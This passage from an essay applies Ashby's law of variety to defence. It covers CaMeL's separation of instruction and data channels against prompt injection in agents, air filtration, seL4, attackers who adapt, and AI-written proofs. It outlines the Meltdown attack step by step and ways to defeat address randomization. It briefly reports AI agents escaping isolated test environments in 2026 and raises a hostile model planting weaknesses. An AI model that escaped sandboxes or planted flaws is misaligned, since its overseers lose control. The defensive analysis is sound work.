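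Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives the agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction channel. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average across five models without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. One model resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading much into that, because the benchmark contains only a fixed set of attacks. The same caution applies to the zeros for CaMeL, although its design also gives a reason to expect them.

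On a second benchmark, made up of professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. More capable models seem better at planning without seeing the data. If this trend continues, general AI will help defenders by letting agents complete more tasks under a fixed constraint, rather than by matching attacks one by one.

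### Respirators, filters and far-UVC light

Airborne microbes travel in particles of fluid that people breathe out, and a filter catches these particles because of their size and motion, whatever microbe is inside. Large particles cannot follow the air as it bends around the filter's fibres, so they hit the fibres. Very small ones move randomly and drift into them. The hardest particles to catch are in between, at roughly 0.3 micrometres, and standards require testing near that size. A HEPA filter has to remove at least 99.97% of them, and the material of an N95 respirator at least 95%. A filter works equally well throughout an epidemic, while the immune system needs time to find cells that fit a new virus.

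Ultraviolet light damages the nucleic acids and proteins that all viruses and bacteria contain. Conventional germicidal lamps can harm eyes and skin, so engineers direct them at the air above people's heads or put them inside ducts. Far-UVC, at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, barely penetrates the dead outer layer of the skin or the film of tears on the eye, so it may be safe to use in occupied rooms. Some microbes take a higher dose to kill than others, so the effectiveness of far-UVC depends more on the pathogen than a filter's does.

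Engineers compare these devices in equivalent air changes. If ventilation replaces a room's air *n* times an hour, and a device removes as many live microbes as *e* further changes would, the steady concentration of microbes falls by the fraction

e/(n + e)

provided that the air mixes well. Eadie and colleagues (2022), in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, released the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* continuously into a chamber with three air changes an hour. Five lamps lowered the concentration by 98.4%, which is equivalent to 184 further changes. By the same formula, a portable filter that adds five changes would lower it by 62.5%. Percentages from rooms with different ventilation are therefore hard to compare.

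Results from rooms in ordinary use are rarer. Buonanno and colleagues (2024), in *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus in an occupied room*, tested four lamps in a room where staff clean mouse cages. The lamps reduced the amount of infectious mouse norovirus in the air by 99.8%, though uncertainty about the airflow makes that figure imprecise. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Conway Morris and colleagues (2022) ran combined filter and ultraviolet units on a ward in Cambridge, England. They found the coronavirus's genetic material in the air on all five days before the units ran, none of the five days while they ran, and four of the five days afterwards.

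It is harder to establish whether cleaner air means fewer infections. Some of the best evidence comes from Escombe and colleagues (2009), who piped air from a hospital tuberculosis ward in Lima to groups of guinea pigs that had no other source of infection. Thirty-five percent of the animals that breathed untreated air became infected, compared with 9.5% of those that breathed the ward's air while conventional ultraviolet lamps were on near its ceiling.

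Trials of air treatment with people have been disappointing. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) put germicidal ultraviolet units in shared areas of four Australian care homes. In the main analysis, the units did not reduce respiratory infections by a statistically significant amount, although a secondary analysis found a modest reduction. Brainard and colleagues (2023) reviewed studies of air treatment and found no strong evidence that it protects people in real settings. Much of the favorable evidence was about microbes in the air or on surfaces.

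Respirators have a similar record. Radonovich and colleagues (2019) assigned staff at American outpatient clinics to wear N95 respirators or medical masks near patients with respiratory illness. Per season, laboratory tests confirmed influenza in 8.2% of the N95 group and 7.2% of the mask group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial had no group without masks, so it doesn't show that either kind is useless.

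These results are compatible with the physics. A lamp in the dining room does nothing for a resident who catches influenza from a nurse in the bedroom, and the nurse can breathe directly on the resident before the air reaches any filter. A respirator protects only while it is worn, and it leaks where it does not fit. American workplace rules assume that a properly fitted N95 lowers exposure only tenfold, half the twentyfold reduction that the rating of its material suggests. The trials mostly measured partial use of devices that work well when they are running and the microbes pass through them. Their results are a fair estimate of what a building's owner would get by buying a few units, but a poor guide to what treating all shared air would achieve, which nobody has tested on a large scale.

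The drawbacks for daily life vary. Respirators are uncomfortable for long periods and muffle speech. Portable filters are noisy enough that people turn them down. Far-UVC lamps produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs and has to be removed by ventilation. Experts also disagree about how much exposure to the light is safe. In 2022, an American body of industrial hygienists adopted a skin limit about twenty times the older international guideline.

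### How complete a constraint has to be

Setting the four side by side makes it clear that no single scale of strength fits them:

| Constraint | Attacks it makes end alike | Basis of the guarantee | Main cost to legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | Inputs that would corrupt memory | Rules of the language, outside "unsafe" blocks | Program stops on an error |
| seL4 | Attempts to reach another component without permission | Machine-checked proof under written assumptions | Fixed parts with narrow connections |
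| CaMeL | Injected text that asks for additional actions | Design of the system, with an unproved interpreter | Tasks not completed, more computing |
| Air treatment and respirators | Microbes in the treated air | Physics and measurement | Noise, discomfort, ozone |

The software constraints rule out certain events, while a filter only makes them rarer. As long as seL4's assumptions hold, a million attempts to cross a boundary are no more likely to succeed than one. If a filter removes 95% of particles, releasing twenty times as many brings exposure back to its original level.

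The burden also falls on different people. Rust and seL4 make more work for programmers while they are building the system, but users hardly notice. CaMeL inconveniences users every time it refuses a task, and operators pay for the extra tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for models. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It reports a token overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's use, compared with 29.6 times for another design in the same test that re-ran its planner at every step. Users may switch off a constraint they find too burdensome, so a weaker policy that they leave on may protect them better.

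Measuring only security hides these drawbacks, because a system that does nothing is safe. In *AI Harness*, Zhong and Zhu (2026) apply Ashby's ideas to the software between a model and its tools. They certify separately that the system stays within safe states indefinitely and that it verifiably reaches its goal in a limited time. They note that a system can meet the first condition by stalling. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL with a way to state requirements about a whole run, including that something must eventually happen. In Ashby's terms, the definition of the acceptable set can then require that the minutes reached Ana as well as that nobody else received them.

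How complete a constraint needs to be depends on what it guards against. An intruder may need only one flaw to take over a computer, so a constraint that covers 95% of the routes may only redirect the attack. An epidemic must keep growing to do the most harm, and it shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose each infected person infects two others on average, half of them in rooms with treated air, and that treatment prevents 90% of the infections there. The average falls from 2 to 1.1, and the epidemic still grows, though more slowly. Better equipment that prevented 99% of the infections in those rooms would bring the average to 1.01. Extending the original equipment to rooms where 60% of infections happen would bring it to 0.92, and the epidemic would die out.

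## Attackers who adapt to a fixed structure

Cleaner air can end an influenza epidemic even if it reaches only some rooms, because the virus does not seek out rooms without filters, as a person trying to spread disease would. Ashby's theory of regulation mostly concerns dangers like influenza. In his basic scheme, the disturbance D "takes an arbitrary value" and the regulator responds to it. An attacker, however, can study a defense for months, buy a copy to practise on and choose when to strike.

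Ashby knew that this was a different case. Late in his book he points out that his outcome table is the same as the "pay-off matrix" of game theory, the mathematics of players whose interests conflict, and that he had not explicitly considered competing regulators until then. He sketches players who keep a strategy while it works and change it when it doesn't. Attackers behave like this, but a fixed structure stays the same until somebody rebuilds it. People who apply the law to conflict often overlook this difference. Norman and Bar-Yam, for example, treat armed opponents the way they treat microbes and traffic elsewhere in their paper. People who argue that defense needs general AI do the same with attackers.

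### Who moves first

R's great advantage in Ashby's game is that it moves second. In his first table, with three rows and three columns, R can always get *a* by answering each of D's moves with the right column. A fixed structure gives up this advantage, because the defender has chosen the column before the attacker picks a row. Each row and each column of that table contains exactly one *a*, so R's results against a D that wants it to fail depend entirely on the order of moves and on what D knows:

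| How R plays | How often R gets *a* |
|---|---|
| Sees D's move, then answers | Always |
| Picks a column at random and keeps it secret | One time in three |
| Fixes a column that D can see | Never |

A fixed response that an attacker can see is safe only if it gives an acceptable outcome against every move the attacker can make. In Ashby's five-row table, column γ gives the acceptable outcome *a* in four rows. If D picks rows at random, R can always play γ and succeed 80% of the time. An opponent who sees this will always pick row 5, where γ fails, so R will never succeed.

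### A wall with one gap

Suppose a fixed structure stops 1,023 of 1,024 possible attacks, and nobody knows which one gets through. If attacks arrived at random, about 0.1% of them would succeed. But an opponent who can try each attack once is certain to succeed. The successful attack is equally likely to be anywhere in the opponent's list, so finding it takes (1 + 1,024)/2 = 512.5 tries on average.

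| Source of the attacks | Average tries until one succeeds | Most tries it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | 1,024 | No limit |
| Opponent who tries each attack once | 512.5 | 1,024 |
| Opponent who already knows the gap | 1 | 1 |

In one of his exercises, Ashby asks how many cards a person must examine, on average, to find a particular one in a shuffled pack of 52. The answer is 26.5 if the person goes through the pack in order, and 52 if they return each wrong card and shuffle again.

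The opponent in the example, trying once a second, gets in after about eight and a half minutes on average. The larger difference comes afterwards, when the opponent can use the gap whenever it likes while random disturbances still fail 99.9% of the time.

Averaging over the attacks hides this. If all 1,024 attacks are equally frequent, the outcomes have an entropy of about 0.011 bits, so by Ashby's measure the structure regulates almost perfectly. If the opponent uses only the attack that works, the disturbances have no variety, and neither do the outcomes, because they are all failures. The repetition factor *k* is also misleading. A *k* of 1,023 sounds close to complete, but the one remaining row matters more than all the others against an opponent who can choose it.

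A defender in this position can protect itself by covering every attack or by limiting the number of tries. A cash machine limits tries by keeping the card after three wrong PINs. A thief who guesses then has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success, whereas one who could try every PIN would be certain to find the right one. An attacker with three tries at the structure in the example would succeed about 0.3% of the time.

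A limit on failed attempts works only if it counts all of them. Suppose 1,024 hospitals run the same software with the same gap, and each shuts an intruder out after one failure. An attacker who tries a different attack on each hospital finds the gap after 512.5 hospitals on average, and can then enter the rest. No hospital has seen more than one failed attempt. To prevent this, the hospitals would have to share reports of failures and close the gap before the attacker found it.

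Attackers can often avoid limits on attempts by practising on their own copy of the target. Anyone can download a web browser and attack it privately a million times. Practising on a bank's staff is much harder, because each failed attempt may warn somebody. Developing a pathogen falls in between, since the work can stay secret but each trial takes time, materials and skill. A defence with one gap may therefore be adequate where attempts are slow and difficult, but nearly useless where attackers can make as many as they like.

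### Attacks from outside the model

A defense that covers every attack on a list can still fail if the list is incomplete. In January 2018, researchers at Google, Graz University of Technology and several other institutions published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on computer processors. Operating systems relied on a simple model of the processor, in which a program that asks for memory it may not read gets nothing, but the hardware did more than the model described.

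To save time, a modern processor works ahead. It begins the next steps before it has finished checking whether they are allowed, and throws the results away if they are not. Meltdown used the traces of that discarded work:

1. The attacker's program asks for a forbidden piece of data, which can have any of 256 values.
2. Before the check is complete, the processor fetches the data and uses it to open one of 256 "drawers" in the program's own memory.
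3. The check fails, and the processor cancels both steps.
4. The contents of the opened drawer remain in the cache, a small store of recently used data that the processor can read very quickly.
5. The program times how long it takes to open each drawer. The quick one reveals the forbidden value.

Each round passes 8 bits through a channel that was missing from the model. Processors had worked ahead in this way since the mid-1990s, so the missing row had been in the real outcome table for more than twenty years. Spectre also exploits working ahead, but it tricks another program into leaking its own data. "Spectre Attacks: Exploiting Speculative Execution" showed that code on a web page could read data from the browser running it, even though the code was written in a memory-safe language. The seL4 proofs are still mathematically valid, but they assume correct hardware and leave out timing,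 so they do not rule out these attacks.

Operating system makers countered Meltdown by keeping most of the kernel's memory out of reach while ordinary programs run, which slowed some programs down. Spectre has no single fix, and researchers were still publishing new variants in 2025. Isolation can also fail for other reasons. In 2026, AI agents at more than one company got out of test environments that their developers had believed were isolated.

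A defender cannot count the attacks it has failed to anticipate, but it can avoid relying on one set of assumptions for everything. For example, an attacker using Meltdown has to run a program on the computer that holds the data. A hospital can block the attack by keeping its most sensitive records on a computer that runs nobody else's programs, even if the processor is vulnerable.

### Making the attacker guess

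Ashby's law also applies to the attacker, who is trying to bring about a particular outcome despite the defender's arrangements. If the defender secretly picks one of many arrangements, and each requires a different attack, the arrangement is the disturbance and the attacker is the regulator. The attacker then needs as many attacks as there are arrangements, and enough information to choose the right one.

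The most widely used defense of this kind is address-space layout randomization. An attacker who exploits an overflow usually wants the program to jump to useful code already in memory, and so has to know where that code is. Without randomization, it may be in the same place on every copy of a system. With randomization, the operating system shifts the code by a random amount when the program starts. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, trace the first implementation to PaX, an addition to Linux, in 2000. Windows and Mac OS adopted the technique later. If the shift has N random bits, a blind guess has a 1 in 2^N chance of succeeding.

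How much this helps depends on N. Shacham, Page and colleagues tested PaX in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004), using 32-bit computers, which left only 16 bits for randomizing the relevant part of memory. They gave a web server a flaw modelled on a real one and repeatedly guessed the location of a certain function. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the request, and the server replaced it with another that had the same layout. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. Since everything in that part of memory moves together, one address revealed all the others. With 65,536 positions, the search needs 32,768 guesses on average, and in the test it took 216 seconds.

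If the time grows in proportion to the number of guesses, a larger random shift changes the picture completely:

| Random bits | Average guesses | Time at the speed of the 2004 test |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 524,288 | 58 minutes |
| 28 | 134 million | 10 days |
| 40 | 550 billion | 115 years |

Shacham and colleagues suggested moving to 64-bit computers for this reason, and most computers are now 64-bit. Faster networks and many computers guessing at once would shorten these times, but each additional bit to guess doubles them.

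Randomness is an unusual defense against AI because a more intelligent attacker is no better at guessing a properly random number. Encryption takes this idea furthest. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the whole design and lacks only the key. If the key is 128 random bits, an attacker making a billion billion guesses a second would need more than five trillion years on average to find it.

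Evans and colleagues describe several ways a capable attacker can get around the guessing. Some attacks don't depend on what the defender has randomized. For example, if a website passes a visitor's text to its database as a command, randomizing where code sits in memory doesn't help. Other attacks use the parts that stay in place, such as the program's own code in one version of Mac OS X that moved the libraries but not that code. An attacker may also get the target to leak the secret, or use the program's own mechanism for applying it. All of these reduce the number of bits the attacker has to guess, sometimes to zero.

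Attackers can also make one guess cover many layouts. In one old technique, the attacker puts a run of harmless instructions before the malicious code, so that a jump to any of them leads to that code. With 127 such instructions, one attack can fit up to 128 layouts, which removes up to 7 bits of uncertainty. The average search in a 16-bit layout then falls from 32,768 guesses to about 256. The repetition factor *k*, which helps a defender when one response handles many attacks, here helps the attacker because one attack works against many layouts.

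Adams and colleagues recommended constant change in every part of a system, which seems natural for a layout that can leak, but Shacham and colleagues found that changing the layout after every guess only doubles the average number of guesses. That adds one bit, the same as putting one more random bit in the original layout. The attacker's task is like the slower version of Ashby's exercise, in which somebody keeps reshuffling the pack during the search for a card.

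Moving-target defenses, which rearrange a running system over time, are more useful against an attacker who first collects information and then acts on it. Suppose an attacker needs three hours to probe a server and build an attack for its layout. If the layout changes every hour, the attack is always out of date. If probing and attacking take four seconds in total, an hourly change interrupts about one attempt in 900. Evans and colleagues conclude that the benefit is often much smaller than people expect and is substantial only where building an attack takes a long time. AI that builds attacks faster would therefore weaken this defense, but not a long random key.

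Failed attacks can also do harm under randomization. A wrong guess usually crashes the program, so repeated guesses can keep a service unavailable. Evans and colleagues count a crash as a success for the defender because it is generally less harmful than a theft. A hospital might accept that reasoning for its appointment system but not for its ventilators.

### Who supplies the variety, and when

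A defender with a complete structure or a long key doesn't have to match attacks one by one, but somebody had to make the structure and get it right. Ashby describes a man whose apparatus suffers hundreds of fluctuations in the mains voltage every second, far too many for him to correct himself. From a catalogue that offers a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer, he orders the stabiliser. His choice of one item out of three amounts to about 1.6 bits, yet the stabiliser makes an enormous number of corrections over the following year. The manufacturer supplied most of the rest of the regulation by designing a device that could do this. A hospital that buys a well-made operating system relies on its makers in the same way.

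Ashby compared his law with the conservation of energy. A crane driver lifts a load by directing power from another source, without creating any himself. Similarly, the law rules out regulation from nothing but lets a regulator use selection that somebody else has done.

Fixed structure can therefore move the need for variety from the moment of attack to the time of design, when mistakes do less harm, but it doesn't remove the need. Suppose a program has twenty flaws and its makers' search has a 90% chance of finding each one. On average two flaws remain, and the chance that none remains is only about 12%. An attacker with an equally good search needs to find just one of them. A proof or a safe language rules out the class of flaws it covers, but both take skilled work, and a shortage of skilled people has kept them rare.

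### Proofs and translations by AI

AI may reduce that shortage. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications, which are exact statements of what a program must do. They asked commercially available language models to write programs along with machine-checked proofs that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, 44% in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where the proofs have to spell out more. The task sets differed, so these figures can't be used to compare the languages directly. On a separate test, where the models only had to write the proof for an existing Dafny program, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of the tasks were small compared with an operating system.

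A larger example came in 2026, when Leo de Moura, who created Lean, described how Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Some weeks later Kiran Gopinathan, a researcher in programming languages, ran a fuzzer on the new library. He found no memory errors in the code that the proofs covered. He did find an overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program depends, and a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs. Like Meltdown, both flaws lay outside the formal model.

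Writing proofs is a good task for AI because a computer can check them, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them, and failed attempts waste only computing time. As with seL4, the weak point is the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. People who understand what the software is for still have to read the specification, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

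Evidence on translation into safer languages is more mixed. *CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can translate 100 C projects into safe Rust that passes a set of tests. In the first results, the best model solved 15 in a single attempt. Newer models probably do better.

Andreas Kling, who leads development of the Ladybird web browser, reported in February 2026 that he had used AI coding tools to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine into about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. He estimated that this would have taken him several months by hand. He chose what to translate and in what order, and required the new code to produce exactly the same output as the old. That check is strict, but matching the old output also preserves any mistakes in the original logic.

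### Builders rather than guards

These results make a middle position plausible, in which general AI helps people build defenses but does not run them. A laboratory or software company uses the AI to search for flaws, write proofs and translate old code. Hospitals and water companies install the finished product, which works without any AI on site. People can check the AI's work before anything depends on it, and nobody has to let an AI act within seconds without approval. A mistaken or hostile model could still introduce a weakness in the parts that no proof covers, so those parts need independent review.

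Supporters of general AI in defense can fairly count much of this as a concession. On this view, some defenders may need very capable AI, especially if attackers use similar AI to study every product after its release. The models in these examples were also mostly general, although again narrower ones might have done as well. But on this view, not every defender needs general AI running at the moment of attack.

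Its most serious difficulty is repairing flaws while under attack. Google's researchers told processor makers about their findings in June 2017, seven months before the public learned of them, and operating system makers needed much of that time to prepare. When attackers find a flaw first, the defender has no such time. Releasing a repair can even help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the repair. AI may write repairs in hours, but a hospital still has to test them and find a time to restart its machines. Until then it has to watch for attacks and respond to them, which is active defense, and a general AI might do that better than the available staff.

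Old systems are another difficulty. A hospital scanner or a factory controller may run for decades, and its manufacturer may have closed or lost the source code. A regulator may require fresh approval after any change. AI cannot easily translate code when the source is missing, or confirm that a translation is faithful when no tests exist. The owner can sometimes put a device in front of the machine to let through only the few commands it needs. Like other fixed structure, this works best when the machine's job is narrow.

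People are the hardest case because, unlike software, they can't be rewritten in a safer language. A key of 128 random bits offers no protection if an employee reads it out to a convincing caller. Designers can limit the damage by giving each employee few powers, or by keeping keys inside devices that never display them. But somebody must be able to replace a lost device, and the caller can ask that person for help instead. The employee then has to judge an unfamiliar story during the call. An assistant that could follow the conversation, check the story and advise the employee would have to work during the attack and be fairly general.
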